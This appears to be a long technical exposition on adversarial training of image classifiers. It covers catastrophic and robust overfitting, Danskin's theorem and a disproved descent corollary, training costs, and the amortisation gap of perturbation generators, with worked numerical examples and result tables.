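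Pan also investigated why training does not repair the damage. He kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust throughout the collapse, and moved in a straight line from this average to the collapsed weights. Along the way, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, but the network lost about 70% or more of its robustness. Because the loss changes so little, almost nothing pushes the optimiser back towards the robust weights. By then the one-step attack has almost no effect, as in the single-pixel example, and the network is in practice training on clean images. Even a search of three small steps failed to detect the collapse, and accuracy under it rose to 86%.

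*SORA* (2026) groups the many proposed remedies into families that include adding random noise and adapting the step size during training. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden trigger in the input that a model has learned to respond to. This is close to Kurakin and colleagues' idea of a network that recognizes the attack's own pattern. Pan measures accuracy under PGD after every epoch and resets the weights to their running average when accuracy drops. He also adds loss terms that keep the outputs for clean and attacked images close together. None of his runs with this combination collapsed, whereas half of his CIFAR-10 runs without the reset did. The reset does not rescue plain FGSM training, where the running average eventually drifts too.

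### Networks that are too small

Training on a strong attack can also fail if the network is too small to resist it. A robust classifier has to separate the boxes of radius $\epsilon$ around the images rather than just the images themselves, which can require a much more complicated boundary. Mądry and colleagues started with a small MNIST network, with 2 filters in its first convolutional layer and 4 in its second, and kept doubling its size. The small networks in this series ended up giving every image the same label under PGD training.

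A constant output makes sense under this objective because no perturbation can raise its loss. If every more informative classifier the network can represent has a higher loss under attack, the constant classifier minimises the objective.

Both of the group's CIFAR-10 networks were large enough to avoid this outcome, and extra width mostly improved clean accuracy. A residual network trained on PGD examples reached 79.4% on clean images and 43.7% under 20-step PGD. A version with layers ten times as wide reached 87.3% and 45.8%.

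### The outer step

For one image, the quantity that the defender wants to lower is the worst-case loss:

$$\varphi(\theta) = \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Its gradient looks hard to compute. The worst perturbation $\delta^*$ depends on the weights, so a change in $\theta$ alters the loss directly and also alters $\delta^*$. A theorem that John Danskin published in the 1960s removes the second effect. If the loss and its gradient in $\theta$ are continuous and there is only one worst perturbation, then

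$$\nabla \varphi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y)$$

In words, the gradient of the worst-case loss is the ordinary gradient on the attacked image, with the perturbation held fixed.

A small change in the weights can move the loss-maximizing perturbation $\delta^*$, but this movement does not contribute to the gradient. If the perturbation of a pixel value is inside its limits, the loss is at a peak there, so a small shift in the perturbation does not change the loss to first order. If the perturbation is at a limit because the loss is still rising in that direction, it stays at the limit when the weights change slightly.

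We can check this by extending the single-pixel example. Let the loss be $\theta\delta - \delta^2$, which is the earlier curve when $\theta = 1$. For $\theta$ between −2 and 2, the worst perturbation is $\delta^* = \theta/2$, so the worst-case loss is $\theta^2/4$ and its slope is $\theta/2$. The theorem gives the same slope with less work, since the derivative of the loss in $\theta$ with $\delta$ fixed is $\delta$, which equals $\theta/2$ at the worst perturbation.

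Danskin's theorem makes adversarial training simple to implement because the optimiser does not have to differentiate through the steps of the search. The developer runs the search, then updates the weights using its result as ordinary training data.

However, the theorem requires the true maximiser. In the example, the correct slope at $\theta = 1$ is 0.5, but FGSM returns $\delta = 1$, which gives a slope of 1. A search that never left $\delta = 0$ would give a slope of zero, and training would stop even though the worst-case loss could still fall. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) also warns that a poor inner solution can produce a zero update.

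Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that their networks do not meet the theorem's conditions. The networks use the ReLU function, which outputs zero for negative inputs and has a kink where the gradient jumps. The group argued that training will practically never land exactly on a kink, and a more general version of the theorem covers such functions anyway. The other problem is that PGD finds local maxima, which may not be the true maximum over $S$. The group argued that a local maximum is still the true maximum over some smaller set $S'$ within $S$, so the update reduces the loss for an attacker confined to $S'$. This guarantee is much weaker than robustness over all of $S$. Their main evidence was that the loss on attacked training images fell steadily during training.

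### When several perturbations are equally bad

If several perturbations tie for the highest loss, $\varphi$ may have no gradient. It still has a rate of change in any direction $h$, which Danskin's theorem gives as

$$\varphi'(\theta; h) = \max_{\delta \in S^*(\theta)} \; h \cdot \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

where $S^*(\theta)$ is the set of all the worst perturbations. The maximum appears because the attacker can switch to whichever of them gains most from the change in the weights.

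Mądry and colleagues stated as a corollary that a step against the gradient at any one of the worst perturbations lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues showed in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (2023) that the corollary is false. The original proof shows that moving along the gradient raises $\varphi$, from which Mądry and colleagues inferred that moving against it lowers $\varphi$. That inference holds for a smooth function, but a function with a kink can rise in both directions.

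Cevher, a co-author, gives a small example. Let the loss be $\theta\delta$ with $\delta$ between −1 and 1, so the worst-case loss is $|\theta|$. At $\theta = 0$ every perturbation is equally bad. The gradient with respect to $\theta$ at $\delta = 1$ is 1, and a step against it makes $\theta$ negative, which raises the worst-case loss above zero.

In that example $\theta = 0$ is already the best possible weight, so no step could have helped. A second weight shows that the method can also miss an improvement that is available. Let the loss be $\theta_1 + 2\delta\theta_2$, again with $\delta$ between −1 and 1. The worst-case loss is then $\theta_1 + 2|\theta_2|$. At $\theta = (1, 0)$ it equals 1 and every perturbation ties. Suppose the search returns $\delta = 1$, where the gradient is $(1, 2)$. A step of 0.1 against it leads to $(0.9, -0.2)$:

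| Update | New weights | Loss at $\delta = 1$ | Loss at $\delta = -1$ | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Against the gradient at $\delta = 1$ | (0.9, −0.2) | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Against the average of the gradients at $\delta = 1$ and $\delta = -1$ | (0.9, 0) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The update lowers the loss for the perturbation that the search found but raises it for the one that the search missed. A smaller learning rate doesn't help, because a step of any size $\eta > 0$ raises the worst-case loss to $1 + 3\eta$.

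The last row of the table shows the idea behind Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), the remedy from Latorre and colleagues. For each batch, DDi finds several adversarial versions of the images and computes a weight gradient for each version. It then looks for the shortest weighted average of these gradients and moves the model's weights in the opposite direction. In the example, the shortest weighted average of $(1, 2)$ and $(1, -2)$ is $(1, 0)$.

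DDi did better than PGD where its theory applies. Latorre and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 in networks with smooth activation functions and without batch normalisation (a standard technique that rescales the values inside a network). They found that DDi improved robustness faster than PGD early in training and made training more stable. PGD was still better in the more common networks with ReLU and batch normalisation, and they had no theoretical explanation for this. Cevher himself says that the lack of a descent direction does not seem to matter in practice, possibly because PGD starts from a new random point each time it returns to an image, so the network trains on many of the tied perturbations over many epochs.

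*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) gives a further reason for caution. It applied DDi to a model that classifies film reviews. Under an attack that replaces words, the model's accuracy was 61.1%, compared with 26.7% for PGD training and 20.4% for ordinary training. But DDi rescales each update to a fixed length, which made the model almost 100% confident in every answer, so the attack could no longer identify which word changes were helping. Once the attacker corrected for this overconfidence, most of the gain disappeared and accuracy fell to 23.1%.

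### The original results

Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD examples alone, with one random start per image. They saw no benefit in several restarts per batch, because each image gets a new starting point the next time it comes up. The table gives their settings and white-box results.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit $\epsilon$ | 0.3 | 8/255 |
| Search during training | 40 steps of 0.01 | 7 steps of 2/255 |
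| Clean accuracy | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| Accuracy under PGD with as many steps as in training | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Accuracy under the strongest PGD attack | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 restarts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |

Ordinary training gives slightly better clean accuracy than adversarial training but almost no robustness. The same MNIST network, trained on clean digits, classified 99.2% of clean digits correctly but only 6.4% after a single FGSM step. The CIFAR-10 network trained on clean images was 3.5% accurate under 20-step PGD.

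On both datasets, accuracy was about four points lower under the strongest attack than under a search as long as the one used in training. The networks' robustness therefore carried over to longer searches, though not completely. The MNIST result was close to a solution for that limit, but the group called the CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory". These figures date from 2017, and better-tuned PGD training has since improved on them.

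### Robust overfitting

PGD training usually avoids the sudden collapse of FGSM training, but robust overfitting can slowly lower its accuracy on attacked test images. Rice, Wong and colleagues (2020) documented this decline in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. Their network's test error under ten-step PGD at 8/255 was lowest, at 43.2%, shortly after they first reduced the learning rate at epoch 100. By the end of training it had risen to 51.4%, even though the loss on attacked training images had continued to fall.

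After catastrophic overfitting, a network resists the training attack even on new images but not a stronger attack, whereas in robust overfitting it resists the attack better on the training images than on new ones. The two also differ in speed. In a comparison that Cevher presents, the accuracy of an FGSM-trained network under ten-step PGD fell from 42.6% at its best checkpoint to 1.5% at its last, while a PGD-trained network lost only about seven points. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) links both declines to the loss of features that several classes share and that the network had learned earlier in training.

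Early stopping limits the damage in either case, but only if the regular tests use a multi-step attack, because a test with the one-step training attack would not reveal catastrophic overfitting.

### What the search costs

Ordinary training needs one forward and one backward pass for each image. Every step of PGD needs another forward and backward pass to compute the input gradient, so training with a $k$-step search needs $k + 1$ of each. Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps for CIFAR-10 and 40 for MNIST, so they needed 8 and 41 of each per image. FGSM needs 2 of each. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so an epoch with a seven-step search takes 400,000 forward and 400,000 backward passes, compared with 50,000 of each in ordinary training.

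How much PGD increases training time depends on what else the training has to compute. Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, measured the increase while adapting an already trained image model to a new dataset. Seven-step PGD raised the time from 2.26 to 13.5 hours (a factor of 6.0) when they updated all the weights, and from 0.71 to 11.98 hours (a factor of 16.9) when they updated only the final layer.

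A rough count of compute explains both figures. Suppose a forward pass takes 1 unit, carrying gradients back to the input takes another, and computing the gradients of the weights takes a third. An ordinary update of all the weights then takes 3 units. Seven search steps at 2 units each add 14, for a total of 17, or 5.7 times as much. Ordinary training of the last layer alone takes little more than 1 unit, but the search still adds 14 because each step has to carry gradients back through the whole network to the image. The total is then about 15 times as much as without the search.

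One way to reduce the cost is to reuse the passes. In "free" adversarial training, which Wong and colleagues describe and compare with their own method, a single backward pass computes both the input gradient and the weight gradient. The algorithm updates the perturbation and the weights together, repeats this several times on the same batch, and cuts the number of epochs to compensate. With the same general speed-ups for all three methods, their CIFAR-10 networks compare as follows:

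| Training method | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from a random start, step of 10/255 | 46.1% | 12 minutes |
| "Free" training | 46.2% | 21 minutes |
| PGD with 7 steps | 50.7% | 69 minutes |

The faster methods saved most of the time but lost more than four points of robust accuracy. Fast attacks can lose less in easier settings. Zhao and Bagchi started from a model that was already robust, and FGSM lost only 0.39 points on average at a limit of 4/255 and 1.39 points at 8/255, in a quarter of the time PGD took. At 16/255, catastrophic overfitting returned when they updated all the weights. Pan's guarded one-step method slightly exceeded a multi-step reference on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, with roughly half the computation.

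PGD also reuses nothing from one search to shorten the next. It discards each perturbation after the weight update and starts again from random noise when the image comes back, even though the network has changed only gradually. Saving old perturbations is not enough to fix this. Wong and colleagues tried starting FGSM from the previous batch's perturbations, which belong to different images, and reached 42.4% accuracy under PGD, slightly less than the 44.0% from a random start.

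## Replacing the search with a generator: how the objective changes

A perturbation generator, by contrast, stores what it has learned about attacking in its weights $\phi$ and reuses it for every image. Given an image $x$, the generator outputs a perturbation $g(x;\phi)$ in one forward pass, and training adjusts $\phi$ to raise the classifier's loss. The objective becomes

$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta, x + g(x;\phi), y)\right] \qquad \text{with } g(x;\phi) \in S \text{ for every } x$$

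Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on this objective in *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack*. They kept the perturbations inside the $\ell_\infty$ ball by ending the generator with a tanh function, whose output lies between −1 and 1, and multiplying the result by $\epsilon$. Hamm and Mehra used the same objective but also gave their generator the correct label.

### From one maximum per image to one maximum over weights

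Equation 2.1 contains a separate maximisation for each image. Together, the solutions form a function $d$ that assigns a perturbation to every labelled image, so choosing the best perturbation for each image is the same as choosing the best function:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right] = \max_{d} \; \mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta, x + d(x,y), y)\right]$$

Here $d$ ranges over all functions with values in $S$. For a finite training set, the equality holds because $d$ is a table with one row per image, and the average loss is highest when every row holds the worst perturbation for its image. For a continuous distribution, some functions are too irregular for the average to exist. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, proved that the equality still holds, with one function per label, if the loss is upper semi-continuous in the input. Every continuous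 loss meets this condition, including the cross-entropy of an ordinary neural network.

The objective changes only when a network replaces an unrestricted function from images to perturbations. An unrestricted function can be written as a table with one perturbation per training image. For CIFAR-10, the table would have 50,000 rows of 3,072 numbers, about 154 million in all, and an attacker could set each row independently. A generator has to produce all of these numbers from one set of weights, so an update that improves the attack on one image also changes the attack on the rest.

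This restriction can only lower the attacker's result. Write $F(\theta,\phi)$ for the average loss under the generator, and $\rho(\theta)$, as before, for the average worst-case loss. For any $\theta$, any $\phi$ and any labelled image, the generator's output is one of the perturbations in $S$, so

$$L(\theta, x + g(x;\phi), y) \;\le\; \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Averaging over the data gives $F(\theta,\phi) \le \rho(\theta)$. The right side does not depend on $\phi$, so the inequality also holds for the best generator. It holds for every $\theta$ too, including the one that minimises $\rho$, and therefore

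$$\min_\theta \max_\phi F(\theta,\phi) \;\le\; \min_\theta \rho(\theta)$$

For a given classifier, the best generator matches the true worst case exactly when a single setting of $\phi$ outputs a worst perturbation for every image, except on a set of images with probability zero. If this holds at the classifier $\theta_g$ that minimises the new objective, the old and new objectives have the same minimum. This is because the old minimum is always at least the new minimum and at most $\rho(\theta_g)$, which in this case equals the new minimum.

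A generator that sees only the image can fail the condition, however large it is. Margossian and Blei (2023) proved in *Amortized Variational Inference*, for a related problem in statistics, that a shared function is always more restricted than separate solutions because it must give identical inputs the same output. In classification, this matters when the same ambiguous image can appear with different labels. The perturbation that raises the loss most when the label is 4 may raise it little when the label is 9. Giving the generator the label as well lets it produce a different perturbation for each case.

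The inequality compares the generator with the true maximum, so a generator can still find stronger attacks than a particular search. After 80 rounds of retraining, Hamm and Mehra's MNIST classifier had an error of 13.1% under a fresh FGSM attack. When they trained a network to attack the same classifier within the same limit, the error was 100%.

### A worked example

A classifier with a single weight $w$ can show how a generator's inputs affect the loss the generator can reach. The classifier gives each input $x$ the score $wx$, and predicts the label +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. The hinge loss, $\max(0, 1 - ywx)$, is zero when the score favours the correct label $y$ by at least 1. The data are two equally likely points, $x = 0.8$ with label +1 and $x = -0.8$ with label −1, and the attacker may move each by up to $\epsilon = 0.5$.

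When $w = 1$, both points have a clean loss of 0.2. The worst perturbation moves each point towards zero, to 0.3 and −0.3, which raises both losses to 0.7. The true worst average loss is therefore 0.7.

If the generator ignores its input, it adds the same constant to both points. Adding 0.5 moves the negative point to −0.3, where its loss is 0.7, but also moves the positive point to 1.3, where its loss is zero. The average loss is 0.35. Subtracting 0.5 gives the same average, and no constant in between does better. A generator that sees $x$ can subtract 0.5 from positive points and add 0.5 to negative ones, which raises the average loss to its maximum of 0.7.

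If the classifier's weight changes to −1 while the generator stays the same, the classifier gets both points wrong, with a clean loss of 1.8. The worst perturbation now moves each point away from zero and raises the loss to 2.3, but the generator still moves the points towards zero, which lowers the loss to 1.3. A real classifier won't reverse itself completely between two updates, but the worst direction for some images can change just as sharply.

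A generator that receives the sign of the input gradient avoids this problem. Wherever the hinge loss is positive, its gradient with respect to $x$ is $-yw$, which changes sign when $w$ does. The rule "move by 0.5 along the sign of the gradient" therefore gives losses of 0.7 at $w = 1$ and 2.3 at $w = -1$, without updating $\phi$. This rule is FGSM, and it is exact here because the loss is linear in $x$ over the relevant range.

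However, a generator that receives the gradient does not always do better than one that takes only $x$ as input. At $w = 2$ both points have a clean loss of zero and a gradient of zero, so the generator that receives the gradient outputs no perturbation. The true worst loss is 0.4, and the generator that takes only $x$ reaches it. Cross-entropy never becomes exactly flat in this way, but its gradient can be very small when the classifier is confident.

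The table gives the average loss in each case. The constant and the generator that sees $x$ stay as they were at $w = 1$.

| Weight | No attack | Constant of 0.5 | Generator that sees $x$ | Generator that sees the gradient's sign | True worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w = 1$ | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| $w = -1$ | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| $w = 2$ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

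### The amortisation gap

The amortisation gap is the difference between the true worst-case loss and the loss that the generator reaches:

$$\Gamma(\theta,\phi) = \rho(\theta) - F(\theta,\phi)$$

The gap is never negative. At $w = 1$ in the example, it is 0.35 for the constant and zero for the generator that sees $x$. *Going in circles is the way forward* (2020), a review of visual inference, compares such a gap to the poor fit of off-the-rack rather than tailored clothes.

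Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, uses "amortized optimization" for any method that trains a model to predict the solutions to many similar optimisation problems, which spreads the computation used in training across them. In one of his examples, a trained network took 0.4 milliseconds to produce solutions to a batch of 1,024 problems, while solving them from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds. Amos calls a model fully amortised if it never uses the function being optimised after training, and semi-amortised if it does. A generator that takes only the image as input is fully amortised, and one that receives the classifier's gradient is semi-amortised.

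The term "amortisation gap" comes from work on variational autoencoders, which describe each image by a probability distribution over a few hidden variables. A shared network, the encoder, outputs the parameters of that distribution. *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (Cremer, Li and Duvenaud, 2018) measured the gap by comparing the encoder's output with parameters optimised separately for each image in a sample of the training set. In nats, the unit of log-probability with natural logarithms, the gap was 1.3 on MNIST, 4.2 on a dataset of clothing images and 37.5 on a simplified CIFAR-10. A larger encoder reduced the first two to 1.1 and 3.1. These sizes don't carry over to adversarial training, because an encoder isn't trained against an opponent, but they suggest that a shared network's gap is larger on more complex images.

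For a large classifier, $\rho(\theta)$ is unknown, so researchers compare the generator with a strong search instead. The search may also miss the maximum, in which case the measured gap is smaller than the true one. Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, made this comparison on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255, using generators that output a distribution of perturbations for each image:

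| Classifier | Accuracy under 20-step PGD | Accuracy under the first generator | Accuracy under the second generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.00% | 9.24% | 9.83% |
| PGD training | 50.03% | 50.46% | 50.36% |

When the group optimised the same kind of distribution as the first generator's, but separately for each image, the ordinary classifier's accuracy fell to 0.00%. The nine-point shortfall therefore probably comes from sharing one generator across images. On the robust classifier the gap was under half a point, so a generator can be nearly as strong as PGD on one model and clearly weaker on another. Both gaps are in accuracy, and the gap in loss can be large even when the gap in accuracy is small.

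### Four causes of the gap

For a fixed classifier, the gap splits into a part that no training of the generator could remove and a part that better training could:

$$\Gamma(\theta,\phi) = \left[\rho(\theta) - \max_{\phi'} F(\theta,\phi')\right] + \left[\max_{\phi'} F(\theta,\phi') - F(\theta,\phi)\right]$$

The first bracket is due entirely to the generator's limited capacity. In the example, the generator can only output a constant, and no constant raises the average loss above 0.35. More weights help only if the generator also has the information it needs. Amos expects fully amortised models to work best when the solution has at most a few thousand dimensions and is predictable from the input. A CIFAR-10 perturbation has 3,072 dimensions, which is near the top of that range. More data does not necessarily require a larger network. In several statistical models, Margossian and Blei found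 that a shared function could close the gap without growing with the number of data points.

Imperfect training can leave a gap even when the network can represent a better attack. Suppose the generator in the example is $g(x) = 0.5\tanh(ax)$, with one weight $a$. At $w = 1$, the loss approaches 0.7 as $a$ goes to $-\infty$. But if training starts at $a = 1$, the generator moves both points away from zero, to about 1.13 and −1.13. The loss and its gradient with respect to $a$ are both zero there, so gradient ascent never changes $a$.

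A developer could also train the generator to copy PGD's perturbations instead of training it on the classifier's loss. Amos warns that copying works poorly when a problem has several solutions, and PGD finds many for the same image. A network trained with squared error to match all of them would learn their average. That average would be a weaker attack than any one of them, since Mądry and colleagues found that the loss dips between them. Training on the loss avoids this because the generator can produce any perturbation that raises the loss.

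The generator can also lag behind the classifier as the classifier changes, since it may have been excellent for the classifier of a few updates ago. The change from $w = 1$ to $w = -1$ is an extreme case, where the gap rises from zero to 1.0. To detect lag, a developer can freeze the classifier and continue training the generator. If the loss rises substantially, the generator had fallen behind or needed more training anyway. If the loss hardly rises while PGD still finds a higher one, the generator probably has too little capacity or its training is stuck.

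A generator that generalises poorly produces weak perturbations for images it was not trained on. Suppose a very flexible generator has memorised the right perturbations for 0.8 and −0.8 but outputs +0.5 for a new point at 0.6 with label +1. At $w = 1$ the loss on this point falls from 0.4 to zero, although the worst perturbation would raise it to 0.9. Adding capacity to fix a generator that has too little can therefore make this problem worse. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018), a study of autoencoders, argues that an encoder with too little capacity has a large gap on the training data, while one with too much generalises poorly. For a perturbation generator, poor generalisation matters most when the generator is used to attack test images. It can also affect training if random crops and flips keep producing images that the generator has not seen.

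### What a low training loss means

With a generator in place of the true maximum, the earlier bound on errors becomes

$$\Pr\left[x + g(x;\phi) \text{ is misclassified}\right] \;\le\; \frac{F(\theta,\phi)}{\log 2}$$

This bounds only the errors that this generator causes with its current weights. A bound for all attacks in $S$ has to include the gap $\Gamma(\theta,\phi)$, because $\rho(\theta) = F(\theta,\phi) + \Gamma(\theta,\phi)$. If the training loss is 0.07 and the gap is 0.5, the bound is about 10% of images for this generator and about 82% for the best attack.

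Training can also widen the gap $\Gamma$, because the optimiser can lower $F = \rho - \Gamma$ either by making the classifier more robust or by moving to weights where the generator attacks badly. The value of $F$ does not show which of these happened. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) describes the same danger for attacks in general. Any practical attack defines a substitute for the true adversarial risk, and a model may improve on the substitute without improving on the true risk. The paper uses gradient-free attacks to reduce the accuracy of several published defences to near zero.

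A classifier trained against a generator can remain vulnerable to gradient-based attacks. Jiang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier against a generator that saw only the image, and it reached 94.5% accuracy on clean images but 0.01% under 20-step PGD. When the generator also received the input gradient, robust accuracy was 51.2%. The group reported that training was unstable without the gradient, so the failure may be due to poor training or to the generator lagging behind the classifier, as well as to limits on what the generator could represent. Hamm and Mehra also found that their CIFAR-10 classifiers trained against an attack network remained very vulnerable to gradient-based attacks.

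*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) presents a method for interpreting a language model's weights that has a similar weakness, although its adversary is a stored set of variables rather than a network. The method carries these variables over from batch to batch and updates them three times on each. The paper acknowledges that the main optimiser could trap the adversary at a poor local solution and make the adversarial loss useless. For evaluation, it therefore starts a new adversary on every batch and gives it more steps than in training.

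### Replacing the limit with a size penalty

A size penalty in place of a hard limit, as in Lee and colleagues' method, makes the problem bilevel. With a squared penalty of strength $c$, it becomes

$$\min_\theta F(\theta,\phi^*) \qquad \text{subject to} \quad \phi^* \in \arg\max_\phi \; F(\theta,\phi) - c\,\mathbb{E}\left[\|g(x;\phi)\|^2\right]$$

The objective no longer has a fixed perturbation set. How far the generator moves an image depends on how much the move increases the classifier's loss, which changes as the classifier changes. A low training loss therefore no longer corresponds to any particular $\epsilon$.

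The penalty also invalidates the usual weight update. Hamm and Mehra write the full derivative of the defender's loss as a direct effect plus the effect of the generator's response:

$$\frac{d}{d\theta} F(\theta,\phi^*(\theta)) = \frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta} + \left(\frac{\partial \phi^*}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial F}{\partial \phi}$$

When both players share the loss and the generator is at a smooth maximum, $\partial F/\partial\phi$ is zero and the second term disappears, as in Danskin's theorem. If the generator is also penalized for the size of its perturbations, it stops where a larger penalty would offset any further gain in loss. $\partial F/\partial\phi$ is not zero there, so an update that holds the generator fixed ignores how the generator's response changes the loss.

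In the worked example, this can push the weight in the wrong direction. Suppose the generator moves both points a distance $d$ towards zero, with a penalty of $d^2$ and no hard limit. For positive $w$, the loss is $1 - 0.8w + wd$ and the generator's optimal distance is $d = w/2$. At $w = 1$, this distance is 0.5 and the loss is 0.7, the same as under the hard limit. With $d$ fixed, the slope in $w$ is $-0.8 + 0.5 = -0.3$, so the optimiser increases $w$. But the optimal $d$ grows with $w$. Substituting $d = w/2$ gives a loss of $1 - 0.8w + w^2/2$, whose slope at $w = 1$ is $+0.2$, so increasing $w$ raises the loss once the generator adapts.

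| Weight | Distance the generator chooses | Loss under attack |
|---|---|---|
| $w = 0.8$, the best solution to the bilevel problem | 0.4 | 0.68 |
| $w = 1$, the starting point | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| $w = 1.6$, where updates with the generator held fixed stop | 0.8 | 1.00 |

Training from $w = 1$ therefore raises the defender's own loss from 0.70 to 1.00. The updates are solving a zero-sum problem in which the defender minimises the loss minus the penalty. The penalty has no gradient in $w$ when the generator is fixed, so including it in the defender's objective would not change the updates. The classifier can lower this zero-sum objective by forcing the attacker to use larger perturbations, which may be a reasonable goal but is different from a low loss under attack.

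A hard limit on the perturbation, such as Jiang and colleagues' scaled tanh, lets the attacker and defender keep the same loss. Their objectives can also differ for other reasons. For example, Jiang and colleagues apply their method to a form of training in which the attacker makes an image's internal features resemble those of another image, while the defender minimises an ordinary classification loss.

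### Three places a generator can enter

So far the generator has solved the inner maximisation, with the data and the set of allowed perturbations fixed in advance. Papers on adversarial training also use generators to define which inputs the attacker may choose and to supply training data. These three uses change different parts of equation 2.1, although a diagram of each can show the same thing, a generator feeding a classifier.

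A generator that defines the allowed inputs replaces $S$. Suppose a generative model $h$ has already learned to turn a code $z$ into a realistic image. The developer fixes its weights and lets the attacker choose any code from a set $Z(x)$ associated with the original image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{z \in Z(x)} L(\theta, h(z), y)\right]$$

The attacker could now change the lighting or the angle of an object, which an $\ell_\infty$ ball of 8/255 does not allow. This objective still requires solving a separate maximization for each image, either by gradient search over $z$ or with a second network that predicts the worst code.

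A generator that supplies data replaces the distribution $\mathcal{D}$. It produces additional labelled images, and the developer runs PGD or another attack on them just as on real ones. The generator does not have to depend on the classifier, and $S$ and the inner search stay the same.

| Role of the generator | Part of equation 2.1 that it replaces | Goal of its own training | Result if it is poor |
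|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the inner problem | The search for the worst perturbation | Raise the classifier's loss | The training loss understates the true risk |
| Defines the allowed inputs | The set $S$ | Produce realistic images | The set omits realistic changes or includes images whose true label has changed |
| Supplies training data | The distribution $\mathcal{D}$ | Produce realistic images with correct labels | The classifier learns from unrealistic or mislabelled images |

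The amortisation gap measures a failure to find the worst input in a given set $S$, so it applies to the generator that solves the inner problem. A stronger search over $S$ can reveal the gap. If $h$ cannot produce some realistic image, no search over $z$ can reveal this, because the image is outside the set being searched. A developer has to check for missing images by comparing the output of $h$ with real data.

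## Choosing what the generator sees and produces

A developer who replaces the attack search with a generator has to choose what the generator receives and what it outputs. The simplest input is the image alone, which Baluja and Fischer used for adversarial transformation networks in 2017 and Xiao and colleagues used for AdvGAN in 2018. Wang and Yu (2019), in *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks*, describe both as attacks on a classifier whose weights never change. AdvGAN also has a discriminator, which keeps the altered images looking similar to the originals.

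In adversarial training the classifier changes after every batch, and a generator that sees only the image gets no information about those changes. Giving it the classifier's input gradient as well provides that information, but requires one extra forward and backward pass per image.

### The gradient alone

Lee and colleagues gave their generator only a gradient. For each image they computed how the probability of the correct label changes with each pixel value, $u = \nabla_x p_\theta(y \mid x)$, and the generator turned this into a perturbation $g(u;\phi)$. They trained the generator to minimise

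$$\mathbb{E}\left[p_\theta(y \mid x + g(u;\phi)) + c\,\|g(u;\phi)\|^2\right]$$

and the classifier to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}L(\theta, x, y) + \tfrac{1}{2}L(\theta, x + g(u;\phi), y)\right]$$

If $c$ is too small, the generator wins trivially with huge perturbations, and if it is too large, the perturbations shrink to almost nothing. The group therefore had to search for a suitable value. The generator's final tanh layer only limits each change to between −1 and 1 on images scaled from 0 to 1, so the penalty has to keep the perturbation small.

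For a single image, lowering the correct label's probability is the same as raising the cross-entropy. But the two goals differ for a generator shared across images, because it has to trade off one image against another. Lowering the probability from 0.50 to 0.49 raises the cross-entropy by 0.02, while lowering it from 0.02 to 0.01 raises it by 0.69. Lee and colleagues' loss weights both changes equally, but a generator trained on cross-entropy gains most from images the classifier already gets wrong.

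A linear approximation shows what this generator can learn. If the probability changes by $\delta \cdot u$ under a small perturbation $\delta$, the generator's loss is lowest at

$$\delta^* = -\frac{u}{2c}$$

This is the gradient, reversed and rescaled. Its size varies, unlike that of a fast gradient step, so images on which the probability changes quickly get larger perturbations. The generator can improve on this formula only where the probability is not linear in the pixels. Lee and colleagues likewise attributed their method's advantage to perturbations that adapt to each image and to the ability to exploit nonlinear patterns. Their generator's perturbations did more damage to a fixed, ordinary classifier than fast gradient steps of the same size, as long as that size was small.

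In joint training, the group updated the generator once on one batch and the classifier once on the next. They argued that the generator stays near its optimum if the classifier changes slowly enough. But they set the generator's learning rate to $10^{-6}$ and the classifier's to $10^{-3}$, so the classifier probably changed much faster than the generator.

The clearest benefit was on clean images. The table gives average test accuracy over 50 runs of a deliberately small network:

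| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.48% | 44.32% |
| Random perturbations | 77.59% | 44.43% |
| FGSM | 78.12% | 45.16% |
| Dropout | 78.49% | 46.29% |
| Generator | 80.33% | 50.44% |
| Generator and dropout | 81.62% | 50.71% |

The evidence for robustness is much weaker. The group tested their networks only with single-step attacks, computed either on the network itself or on a separately trained one. The generator-trained network did better than the FGSM-trained one, but a network can resist such attacks and still have zero accuracy under PGD. Training also took three to four times as long as with the fast gradient method.

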